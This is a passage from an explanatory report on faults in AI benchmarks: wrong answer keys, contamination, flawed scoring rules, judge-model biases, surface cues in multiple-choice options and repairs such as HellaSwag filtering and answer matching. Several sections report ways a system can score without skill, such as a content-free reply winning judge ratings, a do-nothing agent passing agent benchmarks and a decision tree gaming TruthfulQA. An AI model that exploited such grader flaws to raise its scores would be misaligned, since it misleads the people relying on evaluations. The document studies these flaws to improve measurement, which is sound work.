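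OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because OpenAI did not separate the effect of exposure from that of skill. But a score that depends partly on guessing or remembering hidden requirements is a poor way to compare the best models. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

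## Checking the answer key and the scoring rule

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lower scores without any change in the systems' skill. Other faults in an answer key or scoring rule can raise scores.

### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions and the key is wrong for 60 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 94%, because it gets no credit for those 60. This is the highest score a system can get by relying only on the intended skill.

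A system that can correctly answer 80% of the questions will score about 76%. It gets 752 of the 940 questions with correct keys right, and it gets credit on perhaps four of the other 60, when its mistake happens to match the key's. Wrong keys therefore lower both systems' scores and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to about 18.

*TamilEOT* (2026) calculates such a ceiling for a test of whether a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking. One listener checked 197 clips, and the results imply that about 97.1% of the labels are correct. A score much above that would mean the system was matching the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.1%, so most of its errors do not come from wrong labels.

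A system that scored 97% on the invented test must have given the key's wrong answer to at least 30 of the 60 faulty questions. A system with the skill would hardly ever do this by accident. It may have memorised the key or learned the same mistakes from the source that the question writers used. Or the auditors may have been wrong about some of the keys.

Models do sometimes score above an apparent ceiling. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined samples from 15 older benchmarks. In four of them, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rate that developers had reported for leading models. But most of the faults were in the questions rather than in the answer keys. Of 300 GSM8K problems, the researchers removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key for only one. In one problem, a farmer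 shares 40 new cows among his stalls, but one sentence gives him ten stalls and another gives him twenty. The answer is 192 with ten stalls and 176 with twenty, and a model can get credit by guessing which number the question's writer meant. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

Agreement with plainly wrong keys is better evidence. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) tested reward models, which rate answers so developers can train other models on the ratings. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination or too much tuning to the benchmark.

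### Error rates in re-annotated benchmarks

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Weighting the subjects by size, they estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, about half of them because the answer key was wrong. For example, the answer wrongly marked correct for one question was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

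Removing the faulty virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first. However, only 43 questions were left, so each was worth more than two percentage points. The ten models listed scored between 86% and 93% on these questions, a difference of three questions. The change of rank mostly shows that virology scores were a poor way to compare these models, both before and after the correction.

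Harder benchmarks seem to have more faults. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that published evidence directly conflicts with 29% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions, as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. According to an update to the post, Scale AI, one of HLE's makers, ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

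FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult maths problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems, a total given on systems-analysis.ru.

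| Benchmark | Share with a fault | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | Unclear wording, a wrong key, or not exactly one right option |
| GSM8K (300 problems) | 9% | Contradictory, ambiguous or wrongly keyed |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | 29% | Published evidence conflicts with the answer |
| FrontierMath | 42% | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem |

The definitions differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Hard questions are difficult to check, and the way people choose them can also raise the share of wrong keys. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them with wrong keys, and a strong model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It will be marked wrong on 49 of those 980 and on nearly all of the 20 with wrong keys. A "hard" benchmark made from the questions marked wrong would have wrong keys for about 29% of its items, compared with 2% in the original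 test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this pattern in image recognition. It estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, although part of that figure relies on one annotator's judgement.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all of HLE. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the benchmark, but they did not all have wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores, and the reviewers could not establish whether the uncertain questions were faulty. The models they list scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the revised benchmark, with GPT-5.2 going from 33% to 43%.

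Some of that increase may come from the method. The reviewers had access to several leading models' answers while they checked the questions, and this may have biased the new key towards what models tend to answer when a question was hard to settle.

The largest corrections come from physics, where *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that scores on three benchmarks rose by an average of 46 points after experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. The experts examined 152 cases in detail and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them. On the two benchmarks that grade answers with fixed rules, most of the errors came from the grader.

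### Looking for wrong keys

Having experts check thousands of questions is expensive, so auditors usually start with questions that have suspicious results. Stronger models should answer a sound question correctly more often than weaker ones, but they tend to do worse than weaker ones when the key is wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions where a right answer correlates with a low total score or with wrong answers to other questions. On nine benchmarks, experts found faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method assumes that the benchmark measures one skill, so it can flag sound questions if the benchmark measures two skills that are not correlated.

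Auditors also look for questions on which many models agree with each other but not with the key, though the key is often right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked about 1,000 of these questions against authoritative sources. The key was wrong for 24% of them and right for 65%, so in most cases the models had made the same mistake.

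Nananukul and Kejriwal found a higher rate among their medical exam questions. On 94 questions, none of their 12 models matched the answer key, and at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 checked each key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend the key. Claude's objection held up for 59 of the 94. Across the whole audit, 125 objections were upheld. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. No person checked the result, and the auditor may share some of the other models' mistakes.

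These methods miss errors if an auditor checks only the questions that models were marked wrong on. Questions where a model agreed with a wrong key stay in the test, so every correction raises the scores, and the overall error rate remains unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this about its own corrections, which came from questions that one system had answered confidently but received no credit for. Checking a random sample of all the questions would solve both problems.

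### Exact match and word overlap

Even a perfect answer key is of little use if the scoring rule marks answers incorrectly. In question answering, the key is usually a short reference answer. Exact match typically ignores capitalization and punctuation but allows no other difference from the reference.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words that are also in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's words that are also in the answer. F1 is again their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

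| Reference | System's answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 1912 | after 1912 | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| 14 | fourteen | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1912 | It happened in 1912 | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |

The wrong answer gets the highest F1 of the three because it shares one of its two words with the reference. These errors may not average out over a large test, because a system that answers in the style of the references will score higher than one that gets as many questions right but answers in full sentences.

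Listing several acceptable answers in the key helps, but it is hard to think of them all. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30% of the questions in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, mostly because the questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every valid answer.

A looser rule gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. If the reference is "1912", this rule accepts "It happened in 1912", but also "not 1912" and a list of every year from 1900 to 1920. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise benchmark makers to guard against both errors. They found that problems with string matching inflated scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites.

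### Overlap metrics for generated text

A text can have many good translations or summaries, so exact match is useless for scoring them. Researchers have mostly used metrics that measure how much of the wording matches a human-written reference. BLEU, designed for translation, measures the share of short word sequences in the system's text that also appear in the reference, and has no recall component. ROUGE, designed for summaries, is a family of overlap metrics with precision, recall and F1 versions.

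Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022), in *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, examined results on 491 NLP benchmark datasets up to July 2020, leaving out general metrics such as accuracy. BLEU appeared on 61% of the datasets and ROUGE on 23%. In 80% of cases where researchers reported BLEU, they reported none of the other metrics in the analysis. Results labelled "ROUGE" often did not specify the version, so two scores with the same label may not be comparable.

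Both metrics often correlate poorly with human judgement, and researchers have applied them to tasks they were not designed for, including question answering. METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and related word forms, has repeatedly matched human ratings better than BLEU has, but it appeared on only 8% of the datasets. BERTScore compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, so a paraphrase can score well. It did not appear in the data, though it was only a year old at the time.

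Since then, newer methods have joined the overlap metrics without replacing them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. BLEU and ROUGE were still among the most common metrics in 2025. Hardly any papers used judge models before 2023, but 46% of the 2025 papers did, and 43% used human evaluation.

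### Judge models

A judge model can recognise that "fourteen" and "14" are the same answer, but it has biases. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, often favour one of two answers because of its position, and may reward a confident tone or neat formatting when the content is no better. A fixed reply with no useful content has won high ratings on benchmarks that use judge models. Land found that reward models, which do a similar job during training, are better at recognising a preferred style than correct facts.

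Testers can measure some of these biases. They can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. They can also pad an answer without adding information and see whether its rating rises.

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate some of the same answers. For numerical ratings, they report the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", they report the share of matching verdicts or Cohen's kappa, though balanced accuracy may be better for choosing between judges. A high correlation shows only that the judge puts answers in about the right order. If the judge rates every answer 20 points higher than people do, the correlation will still be perfect, but too many answers will reach any pass mark.

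Yang and colleagues found that only 254 (37%) of the 679 papers that used a judge compared it with human judgements. They also collected correlations by hand from 70 papers. Judges agreed moderately well with people about overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Part of the shortfall for fluency may arise because people disagree with each other about it, which limits how high the correlation can go. Still, a judge that rates overall quality well may not rate a particular aspect of it well.

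### Credit for doing nothing

Benchmarks for AI agents often score the result of an agent's actions, such as the final state of a database. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, because doing nothing left the database in the correct state whenever the request was impossible. A GPT-4o agent succeeded on 35%.

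The 38% is a no-skill baseline. The GPT-4o agent presumably completed some tasks that required action, so the baseline doesn't show that the agent had no skill. Reporting scores for possible and impossible requests separately would distinguish the agent from the baseline.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed methods for determining whether an agent has succeeded. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Running an agent that does nothing is a simple check that would catch some of these flaws, but not those an agent has to actively exploit.

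### One system, several scores

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) examined how much the scoring method matters on six multiple-choice video benchmarks. They tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received each video directly, and three agents that searched the videos step by step. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini and one agent, Gaia, on EgoSchema, one of the six benchmarks, which has five options per question.

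| Condition | Gemini | Gaia |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown from the start | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Options shown, video removed | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| No options, Claude judge | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| No options, OpenAI judge | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| No options, answer matched to an option afterwards | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| Options shown halfway through the search | – | 80.2% |
| Options shown only for the final choice | – | 80.8% |

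Without the answer options, Gemini's score drops by 50 or 58 points, depending on the judge. The judges rated each free-text answer from 0 to 100, and Piercy and colleagues counted a rating of 80 or more as correct. The two judges gave Gemini nearly the same average rating, 58.2 and 58.0, but the scores differ by almost 8 points because more of one judge's ratings reached 80. The choice of cut-off matters even more. Across all the benchmarks and systems, multiple-choice scores were on average 13 points higher than free-text scores with a cut-off of 50, and 42 points higher with a cut-off of 90.

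On EgoSchema, the multiple-choice score is probably too high as a measure of video understanding, and the free-text score is probably too low. For example, one question asks for the key techniques somebody used "to work with the clay and clay mould", and the correct option is "C uses a clay mould to shape the clay into bricks." No other option mentions a mould, so a system can pick the right one without watching the video. In free text, the judge compares the answer with the wording of that option, so a system that accurately describes wetting the clay, pressing it and turning out the blocks may get a rating below 80.

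The fifth row of the table supports this. A language model that hadn't seen the video matched each free-text answer to the closest option, and Gemini's score rose to 73.9%. Most of Gemini's answers were evidently closer to the correct option than to any other. But the matching model also saw the question, so it could have used cues like the clay mould.

### When the options help

An agent that sees the options from the start could use them in two ways. They might guide its search, for example by telling it to look for a clay mould, or they might only help it choose an answer at the end. Piercy and colleagues separated these possibilities by delaying the options:

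1. The agent searches the video and answers the question without seeing any options. The researchers save every step.
2. They restore the agent to a chosen point in that search, with everything it had found so far.
3. They show it the options and let it continue. If the chosen point is the end of the search, it can only choose an answer.

Hiding the answer options until the final choice hardly lowered the score. On EgoSchema, Gaia scored 80.8% when it received the options only for the final choice, compared with 81.0% when it had them throughout. Across three agents and six benchmarks, the delay lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. If the options mainly improved the search, the drop should have been much larger. Much of the gap between multiple choice and free text therefore seems to arise at the final choice, when the agent uses the options to turn what it has already found into an answer.

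The researchers also checked whether restoring a saved search raised the score by itself. Accuracy did not change systematically when they restored it without showing the options.

The result does not show that the agents had worked out the answers before they saw the options. At the final step, an agent can reread its search notes with the five options in view. It can also use any cues in the options, as it could in the ordinary test. The experiment rules out a large benefit from seeing the options during the search, but it can't separate better reasoning about the evidence from elimination of unlikely options.

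### A strict scorer and a faulty key

Piercy and colleagues also found a simple scoring fault in QBench-Video, a benchmark about video quality. With the videos removed, the benchmark's scoring program gave Gemini 17.3%, although random guessing would score 37.3%. The program accepts only a bare letter, and 562 of the 868 answers were a letter in brackets. When the researchers accepted those answers, the score for the same run rose to 50.8%.

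Researchers had 34 annotators check the answer key of LVBench, which has 1,549 questions about long videos. Each annotator wrote an answer and noted the part of the video that supported it before seeing the existing key. The researchers excluded 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the key's answer for 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%.

In 94 of the 313 cases, the annotators moved the key to a different existing option. In the other 219, they rewrote the text of the correct option, and a system could often have chosen the original version anyway. Counting only the 94 as wrong, a system that had not memorised the original key could have scored up to about 94% on the full set of questions, so Gemini's 84.1% with that key is not evidence of memorisation. If all 313 keys had been wrong, the ceiling would have been 79.5%.

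The corrected key raised Gemini's score by less than a point, to 84.9%, but raised Gaia's from 82.2% to 86.3%, which put Gaia ahead. Piercy and colleagues present the new labels as a measure of the key's quality and do not treat the new ranking as evidence that Gaia is better.

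## Repairing a benchmark and checking the repair

Correcting a wrong answer key is the simplest repair, because the questions stay the same. Cues in the data and badly written options are harder to fix. The table lists the main repairs and their drawbacks.

| Repair | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop items | Remove the items that experts or a tool flag | Fewer items and noisier scores, perhaps on a different mix of topics |
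| Rebalance | Add items in which the cue goes with a different answer | The new items need checking, and other cues remain |
| Filter | Remove whatever a weak or partial-input model gets right | Stronger models may find cues the filter missed, and sound items disappear too |
| Rewrite options | Replace the options that give the answer away | The new options can contain new errors |
| Change the format | Ask for a free answer, for example | Scoring is harder, and many questions make no sense without options |
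| Narrow the claim | Keep the items but claim less for the score | The score may no longer answer the question people care about |

All of these except the last one change the test, so the repaired version needs the same checks as the original. The checks are most informative if they use models and methods that were not used in the repair.

### How SWAG filtered its wrong answers

Adversarial filtering replaces wrong answers that a classifier can spot too easily. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys."

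The right endings came from real video captions. People who write wrong endings tend to leave cues, so the researchers had a language model write them and then filtered the results:

1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question. A few of these become the current wrong options, and the rest stay in reserve.
2. The researchers randomly put 80% of the questions in one group and 20% in another. On the larger group, they train classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
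3. On the smaller group, they find the wrong endings that the classifiers see through. They replace up to two per question with endings from the reserve that look more real to the classifiers.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random groups until the classifiers stop getting worse.
5. Paid workers read the true ending alongside five machine-written ones. The researchers discard any machine-written ending that a worker calls gibberish or prefers to the true one.

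Zellers and colleagues gave the classifiers only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and probability under a language model, because they wanted to remove stylistic giveaways but keep endings that are wrong for reasons of common sense. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best models of the time got less than 60%.

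### From SWAG to HellaSwag

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on reduced versions of the questions to find out how it reached that score.

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole question | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT could pick out most of the real endings without being given the situation, and many of them even without the word order. The researchers then ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. Its accuracy on SWAG's pool of endings never fell below about 75%, because the old language model's endings were too unlike human writing. When they used endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose from the endings it is given, so better filtering would not have fixed SWAG without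 a better language model to generate them.

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and adds passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60% because many of the "wrong" endings that passed the filter were reasonable. Several rounds of human checking raised their score to 94%. On the full set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

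BERT's score is low partly by design, since the filter selected endings that BERT misclassified. But models that had no part in the filtering also did badly, including one that scored 59% on SWAG and 33% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve. By 2021 a newer model had reached 93% on HellaSwag.

### What the filter left behind

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine the 10,042 HellaSwag questions that researchers commonly test models on.

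| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Nonsense in at least one wrong option | 84.5% |
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7% |
| Another option as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| No sensible option | 4.1% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 3.7% |

The highest figure is not really an error rate, because HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to seem ridiculous to people. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should make sense in some situation, just not the one described. That is a reasonable standard for a test of common sense, since a model can reject plain nonsense without considering the situation. All these figures depend on one model's judgement. An earlier check of 300 questions, which looked for fewer kinds of fault, found errors in 36%.

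The researchers also removed the prompts and left only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, and all ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the prompt. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, because an answer can stay the same when the prompt and the wording of the endings both favour it. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, scored 84% with the prompt and 62% without it, so it kept 63% of its above-chance accuracy. That is still a serious fault in a test of how well an ending fits a prompt.

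GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, filters out most of these types of faulty question. It also leaves out questions whose options differ too much in length and questions that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the prompt. This leaves 1,525 questions, or 15% of the original, so the margin of error for a model that scores 85% grows from about 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points.

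The smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the prompt. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the filter had removed the questions those same models could answer without it. In a stricter check, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so the options in the repaired version gave a trained model more clues to the answer than those in the original.

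### Filtering with one model and testing with another

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether filtering with one model protects a benchmark against others. The benchmark has 11,990 four-option questions from exams for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, in eight random orders for each question, and was right 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov dropped every question the model got right in at least five of the eight attempts, which left 8,128.

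Given only the answer options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Of 18 models that were not used in the filtering, four clearly beat chance after Ovcharov corrected for their bias towards certain answer positions, and the other 14 were within about 3 points of chance. The correction matters because Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% mainly by answering "A" to 92% of the questions.

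However, some of GPT-5.6's success without the question may come from knowing the law. One set of options about what children under 14 may do includes "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the version with "minor" matches Ukraine's Civil Code, and a model needs to know the code to prefer it. Ovcharov objects that such questions test whether a model recognises real law, when they are supposed to test legal reasoning. If so, it may be better to narrow the claim about what the benchmark measures than to filter further, because a stricter filter would also remove questions that test knowledge of the law.

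Rewriting the wrong options lowered the score obtained without seeing the question to 16.8%. Ovcharov considers this just as exploitable, since a system could avoid whichever option looks right. But the gain would be small. If the option that looks right is correct 16.8% of the time, choosing at random among the other three would be right 27.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

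LEXam, another set of law exams, did not have the problem. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

### TruthfulQA and the decision tree

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its 817 questions were meant for free-form answers, but it also has a multiple-choice version with one right answer and several wrong ones per question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes a simple decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% on this version with the question hidden.

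The tree uses two tricks. One set of options is:

- No, water cannot be turned into wine.
- Yes, miracles allow water to be turned into wine.
- Yes, Jesus turned water into wine.
- Yes, water can be turned into wine.

If miracles or Jesus could turn water into wine, the last option would also be true. Only one option can be right, so the two middle options must be wrong. The other trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the only "No" answer. The tree applies each trick separately, then guesses from whichever set of remaining options is smaller.

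Turner got the 79.6% figure by labelling 256 questions by hand, and later noted that a labelling mistake probably makes it slightly too high. When a Gemini model applied the tricks, the tree scored 66.6%. Random guessing would score 22.4%, and GPT-4 scored about 60% at release.

This shows that a system could pass without knowing any facts, but not that GPT-4 or any other model did so. TruthfulQA's makers checked whether any had when they released a new version, which pairs each right answer with one wrong answer expressing the misconception. With only two options, neither trick should work. They reasoned that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models would do better on the old version than on the new one. Nearly all models did worse on the old version, and scores on the two versions were closely related. The makers concluded that earlier results were probably valid,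 but recommended the new version in case future models used the tricks.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a guess is much more likely to be right with two options. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It will score 80% on the new version and 69% on the old one. If it also uses the tricks to solve a quarter of the questions it doesn't know, its old score rises to 77%, which is still below 80%. The makers' test could detect heavy use of the tricks but would easily miss moderate use.

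### The surface cues that remained

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found a different kind of cue in the two-option version. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length, and how much its vocabulary repeats. A simple classifier using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, it labelled 62.5% correctly.

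The negations are only partly an artefact, because many of the questions ask about false beliefs and the truthful answer is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not make the correct answer so easy to guess from its form.

Their repair, Audit-Prune, works in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the six features.
2. Score each pair of answers by how strongly it follows the overall pattern, with more weight on the features the classifier relies on. For example, a pair gets a high score if the true answer contains two negations and the false one contains none.
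3. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier, and repeat until it can barely tell true answers from false ones.
4. Put back any removed pair that does not take the classifier's performance above the chosen limit.

The limit applies to the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A classifier with no skill has an AUC of 0.5. The researchers' classifier had an AUC of 0.715 on all 790 pairs, and they set the limit at 0.53. Meeting this limit left 476 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

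The procedure removes pairs until the classifier fails, so the classifier's low accuracy is not independent evidence that the repair worked. The researchers trained nine other classifiers, based on language models, to judge whether statements are true. They trained one version of each on the full set and one on the cleaned set, then tested both on 131 new questions in which the false answers had the features typical of true ones. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the cleaned set. On 131 naturally written questions, the choice of training set made no significant difference for any classifier. These results are good evidence that the cleaned set is better for training, but weaker evidence about what it measures when used to test a model that has never trained on it.

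Cleaning had little effect on how the benchmark ranks models. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the full and cleaned sets was 0.915. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 for 8% of the sets.

The options also contain clues beyond the six features. Chandak and colleagues trained a model that answered 83% of the two-option questions correctly from the options alone. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, because TruthfulQA's answers are often full sentences. A model that rejects "water can be turned into wine" without seeing a question is doing much of what the benchmark is meant to test.

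Balepur and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from shortcuts in their *BenchMarker* audit. Their tool reports a shortcut only if language models pick the right option without seeing the question and cannot work out the question from the options. On TruthfulQA, the models were right 83% of the time from the options alone, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6% of the questions. That figure is probably too low because TruthfulQA's options often repeat the question's wording, so a model could easily reconstruct the question even if it had chosen its answer by picking the odd one out.

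### Rewritten options with new faults

The audit covered 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each. It checked for contamination, shortcuts, and violations of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, such as having exactly one right answer and plausible wrong ones. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules, a level educators consider unacceptable. For TruthfulQA, 47% of the questions were online. Benchmarks taken from student exams had fewer writing errors but more contamination.

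Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each of these two models by only one place.

Balepur and colleagues then compared HellaSwag and MMLU with later versions meant to improve them. The share of questions with several right answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, as GoldenSwag's makers intended. But the grammar of the options did not fit the question or the other options in 79% of GoldenSwag's questions, up from 68% in HellaSwag.

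MMLU-Pro makes MMLU harder by raising the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing many of the new ones. Average accuracy across ten models fell from 79% to 63%. The share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct, and a model that picks it is marked wrong.

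The new options may be no worse individually than the old ones. If each wrong option has the same independent chance of being correct by mistake, finding such errors in 10% of questions with three wrong options implies a rate of about 3.5% per option, and finding them in 22% of questions with nine implies about 2.7%. The same calculation for implausible options gives 2.4% and 2.0%. But the scores depend on the number of faulty questions, which still doubled.

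The added options also made it easier to answer without seeing the question. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer from the options alone rises from 19% to 34%.

Asking a language model to repair the questions did not solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of the errors in each question. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. These rates are approximate because the tool that listed the errors also checked the rewrites, and it makes mistakes.

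### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. In answer matching, the model under test is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. A judge model without a reference answer has to determine whether the answer is correct, which is usually harder than comparing two answers.

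The first test of the method used MATH, where a program can check the answers. Scott's π measured agreement, correcting for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

| Way of grading | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most of the disagreement for multiple choice came from questions the model got right with the options but wrong without them. Some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. Others may reflect an ability to recognise an answer, which is a different skill from producing one.

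The researchers then had people grade 800 free answers on each of two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of very hard science questions). Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did. Judges that didn't see the reference answer did worse, and the best of them erred mostly by accepting wrong answers.

Model rankings changed when the answer options were removed. Some of OpenAI's small models moved up, while several open models that do well on multiple choice moved down. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models, so a benchmark that seems nearly solved may be useful again without its options. The new format also cost no more to run, because models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

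The main drawback of answer matching is that many questions have to be removed. Multiple-choice questions often rely on their options to show what kind of answer is expected, as "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" does. Removing questions that were too vague or had several right answers left fewer than half, with a higher proportion from science and maths. The agreement figures for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond apply only to these selected questions. Without such selection, a judge may reject an accurate answer that is worded differently from the reference, as Piercy and colleagues' experiment with videos shows. Answer matching is also unsuitable for tasks such as translation, where a reference can't represent all the good answers.

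The score also depends on the matcher. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings were very stable across three matchers, but they didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested this and found that neither these tactics nor long-winded answers raised scores. The choice of matcher mattered more, as Gemma-2-2B, a small and fairly old model, gave far higher scores on GPQA-Diamond than the other matchers did. A tester should therefore check the matcher against human grading on the benchmark being used, and use the same matcher for every system.

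### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that trying to balance away every cue is bound to fail. They describe SWAG, HellaSwag and several similar benchmarks as an arms race in which the makers filter out the cues that current models can use, larger models find subtler ones, and the benchmark is almost solved within a year or two. As their example of four reviews showed, balancing single words still leaves cues in pairs of words, while balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether a useful middle point exists and whether a filter could find it.

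They also think complete balance would be undesirable because it would remove useful default assumptions, such as the assumption that a question about the US president means the current one. They would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and train them less on each benchmark.

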